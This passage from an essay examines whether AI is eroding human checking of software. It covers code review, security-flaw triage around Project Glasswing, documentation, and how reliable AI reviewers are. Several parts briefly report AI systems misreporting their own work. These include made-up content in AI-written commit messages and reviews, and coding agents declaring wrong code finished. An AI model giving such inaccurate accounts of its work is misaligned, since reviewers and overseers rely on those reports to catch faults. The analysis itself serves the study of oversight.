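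This doesn't necessarily contradict automation bias. Changing an answer in that experiment took one click, while finding a fault in code can take an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

A developer can therefore be wary of AI in general and still accept its code without checking it closely. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of the practitioners surveyed said they always or often verified AI-generated code, and only 44.5% mostly or completely trusted it unmodified. Those answers don't show how well they checked it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the people who missed hidden faults were confident in their solutions.

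### Losing practice

Reviewers also need enough skill to recognise a fault. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can remove the practice its supervisors need. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise the argument, people who move from doing routine work to supervising it get less of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. The failures they must handle are often unusual ones, which take more skill than the routine work did.

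Developers report losing some kinds of practice when they work with AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they said they stepped through code less often, read less documentation and reviewed fewer pull requests. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs, so they may still be getting one of the most useful kinds of practice for a reviewer.

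The best-known measured case of possible skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations that experienced doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth.

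If the doctors came to depend on the AI, they did so remarkably fast. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly choose which doctors would use AI. The centres were also doing many more colonoscopies by the second period, so fatigue or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

### Learning a skill with AI

People who learn their trade with AI may never build the skill. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They gave a random half of the programmers an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

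The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz on average, which Shen and Tamkin report as a gap of 17%. They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was faster but trailed the others by even more on the quiz.

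The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
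| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Participants chose these approaches themselves, so the people who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The groups were also tiny, and a quiz taken right after a short task can't show what someone would know after a year of working this way.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand their own code in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The agent's users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about how their code worked. When everyone had to add features without the agent, its users did slightly better on average, apparently because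 they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent's users did worse.

With the agent, novices submitted games as accurate as those of stronger programmers but understood their games less well. A manager who looked only at the finished games couldn't have told which students were ready to review someone else's work.

### Where the next reviewers come from

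Catalini and colleagues warn that cutting junior jobs leads to a loss of future checkers, because people become experts by doing routine work. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Their "Codifier's Curse" affects existing experts. A senior reviewer who corrects an AI's work or writes down how she spots faults produces training data for her replacement, though it can still be rational for her to do so.

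The loss of juniors would take years to show. Suppose an industry has 100 expert reviewers, each of whom trains for five years and then works for 20. It needs five new experts a year to maintain that number. If companies halve their junior hiring today, the number of experts stays at 100 for five years, falls to about 87 after ten, and eventually drops to 50. A single company has little reason to prevent this, since it would pay to train juniors who could then leave for a competitor.

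Both arguments depend on what AI can do by then. If it learns to check as well as the experts who trained it, the industry may manage with 50. If it learns to find only the faults that experts could describe, companies may lose the people who would have noticed the rest.

AI could also train people faster. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to help people master skills sooner. A learner could review hundreds of faulty programs in a month and learn immediately what she had missed, instead of waiting for real faults to turn up. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the other three. They resolved 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They may have become better at checking, or just realised that the agent's code contained hidden faults.

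Evidence on whether junior jobs are disappearing is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used American payroll records and reported in 2025 that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% since late 2022, while older developers kept their jobs. AI may not be the only cause, because interest rates had risen and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring sprees. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found practically no effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in Danish records up to 2024. Their averages cover workers of all ages, so a fall among the youngest might not show up.

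Job numbers are a poor guide to training. A junior developer who keeps her job but pastes in whatever the AI produces may learn very little, while one who questions the AI about every change may learn faster than her predecessors did. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) concludes that existing data can't settle whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Usage records don't show what people could do without AI, and the controlled experiments cover only small groups in narrow settings. Fan proposes giving consenting users tests to take without AI, linking the results to their usage records, and randomly varying whether the AI they use gives them answers, hints or feedback.

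## Whether security review and documentation follow the same path

In code review, AI gave people more work to check. In security, it has also taken over much of the checking, the search for flaws that an attacker could use. Security is still not a clear exception to the newsroom pattern, because somebody has to check each reported flaw, and AI now produces these reports much faster than people can deal with them.

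### Which stages AI has made cheap

Security review has five stages. Someone finds a possible vulnerability, and someone then confirms it, usually by reproducing the problem and working out whether an attacker could reach it. Vulnerabilities are then ranked by how much damage they could do, so that the worst get attention first. A developer fixes the code and tests that the fix breaks nothing else. The last stage is disclosure, which tells users they need to install the fix. By convention, finders publish details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a fix is available, whichever comes first.

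Finding security flaws has become much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and fix what the model found.

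AI is less dependable at rating the severity of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings that Claude and software maintainers gave to the same flaws in open-source software. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own software. But the reviewers Anthropic relied on also thought the model exaggerated. By May they had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, and they agreed with 62% of those ratings.

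People often disagree with each other too. For the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three security specialists rated a sample of vulnerabilities, with two independently rating each one. Their ratings matched for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities (12%). This is a strict test, because a rating has eight parts and two people who differ on one part may still both call a flaw critical. The result suggests that some of the gap between Claude and the maintainers is ordinary disagreement, though that can't explain why Claude's ratings were so much higher overall.

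### How many of Glasswing's flaws have been fixed

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. Outside security firms check some of the findings before Anthropic reports them, while others go straight to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, last updated on 2 November. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied down its totals for 22 May, and Anthropic's update that day gives the other figures needed for a comparison:

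| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| – without an outside check first | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled. Maintainers fixed about 530 flaws in those five months, while Anthropic reported about 3,500 more. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November queue even if no new reports arrived. The outlook is probably better than that, because fixes come some time after reports, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports will turn out not to need a fix.

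Many findings had not reached the maintainers by November. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 of them, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 after such a review. It blames limited capacity for much of the delay.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September. That count comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a separate list of 7,349 findings that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. The dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Depending on which record is right, maintainers had fixed 4% or 12% of the reported flaws.

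VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws. This makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because nobody had told them about most of those flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's, accepts some of the criticism but finds that some is based on a misreading. It also notes that the dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

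Companies may fix flaws in their own products much faster than open-source projects do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic chose these examples, and we can't work out what share of flaws the customers fixed without knowing how many they found. Still, we would expect this difference if organisations put more effort into checks when they bear the loss themselves.

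### The people who confirm reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a small team handles reports of security flaws in it. In January 2026 the project ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for finding flaws, because too many of the reports were AI-generated nonsense. Asking people to declare that they had used AI had worked for only a few reports before they stopped admitting to it.

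Better AI then increased the workload. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who wrote in May that reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024, and that their quality was higher than ever. Stenberg was working more than he ever had. A maintainer can often dismiss a bad report quickly, but has to investigate a long, detailed and credible one.

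Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. It made an exception for customers with paid support contracts, according to LinuxBot's *Stenberg* (2026), a repost of an LWN news item. Paying customers therefore kept the team's attention when it ran out of time. Afterwards, Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the month had gone fine and that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

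The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, followed curl's example and paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency came up. The foundation announced 34 vulnerabilities that September, more than in any earlier month, despite stopping work halfway through. An unreported flaw can go unnoticed for years, so the lack of an emergency doesn't show that the pauses were harmless. They may still have been worthwhile if they kept exhausted volunteers from quitting.

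curl's records also show how much work a report can create even when the bug is real. In October 2026 Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves it to the maintainers to validate what it finds. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports to curl from this service. curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor ones and had yet to assess the other nine. So it accepted 24% of those it had assessed, whereas the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed.

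The two rates measure different things. The firms count a bug as valid even if somebody has already reported it, or if the maintainers won't fix it because it affects code that attackers can't normally reach. curl's maintainers judged whether each report described a vulnerability they needed to deal with. The reports they received also hadn't been through the firms' checks, and 25 reports to one project are weak evidence of the rate elsewhere. But maintainers must spend time on a report before rejecting it, so the firms' 94% understates how much of their time goes to reports that lead to nothing.

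### The National Vulnerability Database

Organisations need to know which published software flaws affect them and which to fix first. Many rely on the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Each published flaw has a standard identifier called a CVE. The database's analysts add information to the CVE's record, such as a severity score and a list of affected products that security tools can read. They do not retest the flaw, so their work belongs mostly to the ranking stage.

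The database fell behind before AI tools were finding flaws in bulk. In February 2024 the contract for its analysts lapsed, and work nearly stopped. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had also stopped its contribution, which made up about half of the database's funding in 2023. The inspector general found that the NIST manager responsible was unwilling to ask for more money because of competing priorities. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

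The backlog therefore began with a loss of money, as the cuts at newspapers did, and then kept growing because of the volume of new flaws. The inspector general found that it rose from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. It reached this record level even though analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026).

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every published security flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that could cause the most widespread harm and lists the rest without scheduling any analysis. It also moved the backlog of flaws published before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. The queue shrank mainly because NIST no longer commits to analysing every flaw in it. Users can still request analysis of a particular flaw by email.

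The inspector general's evaluation, published in May, projected more than 60,000 CVEs for 2026, but VulnCheck had already counted 93,450 by 9 November. Even at their record 2025 pace, the analysts could have processed less than 40% of those. Glasswing can't be the main cause of the increase, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the CVEs, about 0.5%. Other people also use AI to find flaws, but nobody knows how many of the CVEs they found.

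NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to flaws that already had one from the submitter, often the software's maker. It had defended its scores as an independent check on submitters who might be biased. The inspector general replied that NIST had provided no evidence of bias, and estimated that less scoring would free about $800,000 over two years. Most flaws still get a score, but many don't get one from an independent scorer. This is the closest parallel in security to The New York Times closing its separate copy desk.

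NIST's new policy may well be sensible, as a similar policy was for the company that checked only its riskiest items. But it works only if NIST recognises the most harmful flaws and processes them in time. NIST always gave priority to flaws that attackers were known to be using, and the inspector general still found that 34% of them took longer than one weekday to process.

### Agents' security changes

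In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how carefully people review new code that affects security, which the load on maintainers and analysts doesn't show. They used the AIDev collection of agents' pull requests, searching titles and descriptions for words such as "password" and "vulnerability". They read the 2,598 matches and kept the 1,293 that were about security, or about 4% of all the agents' pull requests. They did the same for people's pull requests in some of the same repositories.

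| | Share merged | Median time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
| People, security | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

Agents' security changes also drew an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for their other changes. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are particularly careful with security changes from agents. If they are right, this is good evidence against premise 3, because people would still be checking the riskiest work closely.

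However, size explains most of the difference in merge rates. Siddiq and colleagues used description length as a rough measure of a change's size. Three-quarters of the agents' security changes had long descriptions, compared with 29% of their other changes, and projects merge fewer changes with long descriptions whatever their subject. If agents' security changes had merged at the same rate as their other changes with descriptions of similar length, 66% would have merged. Description length therefore accounts for about 11 of the 16 percentage points between the two groups, and the remaining five or so could reflect extra caution about security.

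The difference in time is also smaller than the overall 35-fold gap suggests. OpenAI's Codex opened about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, and half of its non-security ones closed within about a minute, which pulls the overall figure for non-security changes down to seven minutes. Comparing changes from the same agent is fairer, and security changes still took longer, either because reviewers spent more time on them or because they waited longer in queues. Security changes from GitHub's Copilot took a median of 18 hours to close, compared with 13 for its other changes, and those from another agent, Devin, took 24 hours, compared with eight.

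Agents' security changes closed sooner than people's. This doesn't suggest that reviewers were especially cautious with agents, but the two groups of changes came from different mixes of projects. The data end in 2025, before the latest increase in the number of agents' changes.

The study also covers only changes whose descriptions mention security. A reviewer who sees "password" in the title knows to be careful, but gets no such warning about a flaw in a new search box or file upload. The Microsoft developers whom Bacchelli and Bird studied rarely commented on security. Reviewers may be checking labelled security work well while missing security flaws in ordinary changes.

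### Writing documentation and keeping it true

Software documentation includes manuals, installation guides and the notes that developers write for each other. Writing it is production, and comparing it with the software is verification. Documentation needs repeated checking, unlike a story that a copy editor checks once before publication, because a change to the code can make an accurate page false even if nobody has edited the page.

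Suppose a product has 200 pages of documentation, and changes to the software make 1% of the accurate pages false each month. A technical writer has time to recheck 50 pages a month, so she gets to each page every four months. At any time, about 2% of the pages, or four of them, are wrong. AI then triples both the number of pages and the speed at which the software changes, while she still rechecks 50 pages a month. She now gets to each page once a year, and about 16% of the pages are wrong at any time. That is nearly 100 pages, more than 20 times as many as before.

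In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that documentation was the main purpose of 12% of agents' pull requests in the AIDev collection and less than 10% of people's. Removing code can make documentation elsewhere out of date, and projects removed agents' code more often and sooner than people's. They removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, typically after three days, compared with 4.1% of those that people had added, typically after 34 days.

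These figures show that agents are publishing more documentation, but a count of pages can't show whether anybody checked it. To tell whether checking has also increased, a documentation team would need to record how often someone compares each page with the software and how many mistakes they find.

### Descriptions that match the code

Code reviewers depend on documentation, particularly the description that comes with a pull request. A fault is a difference between what code does and what somebody wanted it to do. The code shows only what it does, so the reviewer has to learn what was wanted from the description, an earlier request or the author.

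A pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved steps that each have a short message. Pham and Ghaleb measured how well these messages and the description of the whole pull request match the changes, using samples of 647 pull requests from agents and 571 from people. They had one language model write its own message for each code change and a second model measure how close in meaning that message was to the real one. Agents' commit messages scored 0.72 and people's 0.68. When they compared pull request descriptions with the commit messages, agents scored 0.86 and people 0.88. Agents therefore seem slightly better than people at describing single commits and slightly worse at summarizing whole pull requests.

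Both differences are small, and the scores measure similarity rather than truth. "Checks every field for invalid input" and "checks every field except the address for invalid input" are very similar, but the difference could matter a great deal to a reviewer. The second comparison doesn't involve the code, so an agent that makes the same false claim in its commit messages and its description gets a high score.

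Pham and Ghaleb also cite earlier research that looked directly for made-up content and found it in about 20% of AI-written commit messages and 50% of AI-written code reviews. Today's agents may do much better, but even one false description in 50 would be a problem for a reviewer who has no time to read the code and relies on the description.

An accurate description can also hide a fault. Suppose a developer asks an agent to let customers claim refunds, but never more than they paid. The agent forgets the limit and then writes a description from its own code: "Lets customers claim refunds." The description matches the code, so a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong. She can notice the missing limit only if she knows what the developer asked for. Descriptions written from the code are therefore least useful for catching cases where the agent misunderstood the task.

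### What the job figures show

In August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of information security analysts would grow by 29% and software testers by 10% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. It projected growth of only 1% for technical writers and for editors. These projections don't suggest a general collapse in checking work, but they predate Glasswing and most of the recent rise in vulnerability reports.

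The bureau's estimates don't yet show the growth it expected in the number of testers. It estimated that there were roughly 200,000 in 2024 and about 187,600 in 2025. It doesn't design these estimates for year-to-year comparison, so part of the fall may come from changes in the data.

The occupational categories also correspond poorly to checking work. Information security analysts include people who monitor networks and plan defences as well as those who look for or confirm software flaws, so the category could grow by 29% without anybody spending more time on vulnerability reports. Volunteers who confirm reports for open-source projects aren't counted in it because they aren't paid for that work, and code reviewers mostly count as software developers.

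The "technical writers" category covers both writing documentation and keeping it accurate, which the same people often do. The number of jobs would stay the same if AI took over the writing and they spent all their time checking, or if they stopped checking in order to publish more. The "editors" category likewise includes people who commission articles and people who correct them, though the bureau counts proofreaders separately. As with the newspaper census, these figures can show that an occupation is shrinking, but not whether less checking is being done.

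### The roles compared

Separate checkers are more likely to survive in security than in newspaper copy editing, at least inside companies, because software makers bear more of the loss when something goes wrong and outsiders increasingly require the checks. A software maker can lose customers after a serious breach, and from December 2027 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require companies that sell software there to test its security regularly and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The act largely exempts volunteers who give their software away, even though many companies build products on that software. These volunteers have the heaviest load and the least outside support.

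Documentation looks more like copy editing. Most of its mistakes waste a little of each reader's time, and few readers complain. Most companies don't have to keep it accurate unless they make regulated products such as medical devices and aircraft. It is easier to check than a news story in one respect, because a machine can run the code examples in a manual and report any that no longer work.

| Role | Who bears most of the loss | How soon errors show | Does law require the check? | Can a machine test the result? |
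|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper copy editor | Readers and the people in the story | Within hours, or never | No | Spelling and style, but few facts |
| Code reviewer | The company for outages, users for many other faults | Minutes for a crash, years for some security flaws | Rarely | Partly, where tests exist |
| Software tester | The same as for code review | The same as for code review | Only for some products, such as medical devices | Often |
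| Company security staff who confirm flaws | Customers, and the company after a breach | Often only after an attack | Increasingly | Often whether the bug is real, less often how much it matters |
| Volunteer who confirms flaws | People and companies that use the software | Often only after an attack | Mostly not | The same as for company staff |
| Vulnerability database analyst | Organisations that rely on the database | Often only after an attack | In part, but no law sets how many flaws to process | Product lists partly, severity less so |
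| Technical writer who keeps documentation true | Users and later developers | When somebody follows the instructions | Only for some regulated products | Code examples and links, but not explanations |
| Financial auditor | Investors and lenders | Months or years | Yes, for companies that sell shares to the public | Arithmetic, but not whether the records are honest |

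## Whether AI can take over the checking

Code reviewers, volunteer maintainers and database analysts all have more to check than they have time for. The obvious remedy is to have AI do the checking as well. If AI checkers miss no more errors than people did, premise 4 is false, and losing human checkers does much less harm.

### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people should stop reviewing most code. He argues that agents can meet all four goals of review more cheaply: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He calls human review of AI-written code a dead end, because people approve plausible code without seeing its subtle mistakes and because the queue grows as fast as AI's output. Developers at large companies already spend 10–15% of their hours on review, while the bugs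 that only a person would catch are getting fewer. He concludes that compulsory human review is no longer worthwhile for routine changes. People would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which somebody must be legally accountable.

In a short blog post, Monperrus reduces the argument to a rule, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and applies it to research papers too.

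*The End of Code Review* reports no new experiment. Its main evidence is SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs on which agents' success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% by late 2025. It also cites evaluations of AI review tools from 2022 and 2023. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the case is probably stronger now than this evidence suggests. The bigger problem is that SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix a bug described in a report, while a reviewer has to notice a bug that nobody has reported.

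Monperrus is right that human review is often weak. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of hidden faults, and the company that tripled its output couldn't keep up its human review coverage. But he supports his claim that people rubber-stamp AI's code with a paper from 2015, long before coding agents existed. Weak human review also doesn't show that AI review is any better, and an AI's approval can give false assurance too.

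His claim about spreading knowledge is the least convincing. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. More than 95% of AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed other people's code, they used 31% of their comments to try to understand the change, often by asking the author why it was needed. Agents could explain far more if developers asked them to. But a human reviewer learns the code by reviewing it, whereas a colleague learns from an agent's review only by choosing to read it.

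Monperrus's comparison of costs and benefits is incomplete because he doesn't estimate the value of having people catch bugs. Completing it requires knowing how many bugs an AI reviewer finds and how many more a person would find.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest had escaped and were fixed later. The AI reviewers weren't told that there was a bug to find, and they succeeded if one of the five comments they ranked highest identified it.

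The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found 71.9% of the bugs, at a cost of about $3 and ten minutes per change. Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months older, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had escaped them. For 100 bugs of each kind, that means:

| Reviewer | Found, of 100 that people caught | Found, of 100 that people missed | Escaped, of 200 |
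|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI only | 80 | 64 | 56 |
| Both | 100 | 64 | 36 |

The AI reviewer alone catches more bugs than people alone, but taking people out of the pair raises the number of escaped bugs by more than half. The first row is less informative than it looks, because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, which set people's catch rate at exactly half. The team found similar numbers of both while collecting the data, but only after sampling and filtering that could have changed the ratio. All 1,000 bugs were also ones that somebody eventually noticed.

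*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The best systems it tested found only about a third of 174 known bugs, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. The benchmark uses only bugs that had escaped review, and its best systems ran on older OpenAI models. One of these models, GPT-5-mini, found 33.7% of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in the test by Yang and colleagues. The difference between the two results therefore comes mostly from Yang and colleagues using newer models and including bugs that people had caught, which are easier to find.

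AI reviewers do worse on private code. When Yang and colleagues ran four leading models on 800 changes from two large company repositories, performance was as much as 25.5% lower than on public projects. A reviewer could see 46% of the bugs in the public projects from the changed lines alone, compared with 23% in the company code. Finding the other bugs required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaved when it ran. The lower share in the company code explained about a fifth of the drop. Models may also have seen some of the public projects' later bug fixes in training.

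Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in just 8% of their steps.

These results allow a rough estimate of the missing cost comparison. In the earlier example, 2% of changes contained an error, each missed error cost the company $1,000, and a human check cost $20. An AI review that finds 72% of errors saves about $14 per change and costs $3, so it is worth buying. Adding a human check raises detection to 82%, which saves only another $2 per change and costs $20. The human check pays for itself only when a missed error costs about $10,000 or more. So Monperrus is probably right about many routine changes, and right to keep people checking the risky ones.

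### False alarms

Every change in the test by Yang and colleagues contained a known bug, so the test can't measure how often the agents would object to sound code. A reviewer that objected to everything would have missed none of the bugs. Opus 5 raised about six points per change, and only one of them had to match the known bug for the catch to count.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often models accept wrong code and reject correct code. They collected pairs of finished implementations by the same coding agent for the same request, one that passed hidden tests and one that failed. They then had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accept or reject each implementation. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. No model's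 rejection rate for wrong code was more than 15 percentage points above its rejection rate for correct code.

These cases were hard because the agent that wrote the wrong code had already tested it and reported it as finished. But these are the errors a reviewer most needs to catch. The models might also have done better with more information about each project. Even so, finding a known bug somewhere in a list of comments is evidently much easier than deciding whether a change is good enough to merge.

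*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a test of an AI auditor on short programs that had passed their visible tests. The auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs in a single reading. After eight separate readings it had caught 30.0%, but it had also objected to 16.0% of the correct programs. At those rates, a company that applied eight readings to 1,000 changes, 20 of them defective, would catch six defective changes and get about 157 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real.

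Records from real projects also suggest that much AI feedback is of little use. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code that agents suggested in reviews and 56.5% of the code that people suggested. They looked at 383 of the agents' unadopted suggestions and judged 28.7% incorrect and 16.4% unnecessary. In another 24.0%, the agent had found a real problem but the developer had fixed it in a different way, so the adoption rate understates how often agents are right. The data also predate the latest models.

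False alarms matter most when a person has to deal with them. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told two coding agents that some of their correct work was wrong. In about 98% of these cases, the work still passed after the agent tried to repair it. Falsely rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of projects completed by at most two percentage points. If agents both write and repair the code, as Monperrus proposes, a company can tolerate a reviewer that raises false alarms fairly often. The errors the reviewer misses are then the bigger problem.

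### When two checkers miss the same error

Adding a second AI reviewer can help catch those errors, but it helps less the more often it misses the same ones as the first. Suppose some code contains 100 errors and each of two checkers misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker catches 80% of the 20 that got past the first, and four escape. If the second always misses what the first misses, all 20 escape.

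Real pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. When both checkers miss the same share *m* of errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, it becomes:

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20%, this gives 4% plus 16% times the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, of 100 |
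|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.26 | 8.2 |
| 0.36 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 20 |

The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 models with downloadable weights. The models classified claims as true or false, and the researchers read each classification from the model's internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

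Other measurements also show substantial overlap. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Together they were worth about two independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

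In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this still holds, the problem gets worse as models improve, though there are also fewer errors to share. These results support the assumption of correlated errors in Catalini and colleagues' model.

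A model can sometimes recognise flaws in its own work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 provably insecure programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. But the test included no secure programs, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have got a perfect score.

Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the flaws it tends to produce. To reduce missed defects in general, he proposes that several agents, possibly based on different models, review each change and that all of them must agree. In the example with 100 errors, using two checkers from different families instead of the same family reduces the shared misses from 9.8 to 8.2. Replacing one of the two checkers with one that misses 15% of errors instead of 20% gives the same reduction. In the actual data of Gorbett and colleagues, pairing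 different families lowered the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether reviews by different models find more errors than repeated reviews by one model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a second model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the second model alone, which may have been the stronger reviewer. Yang and colleagues combined three reviews of each change, and found slightly more bugs when one model did all three than when three different models did one each.

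Requiring every reviewer to agree also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each independently object to 16% of sound changes, at least one will object to 29% of them. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three groups of models, detection rose to 48.2% but false alarms rose to 36.0%. Pairwise correlations can also make a large panel look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models failed together on open-ended mathematics and code several times as often as their pairwise correlations implied.

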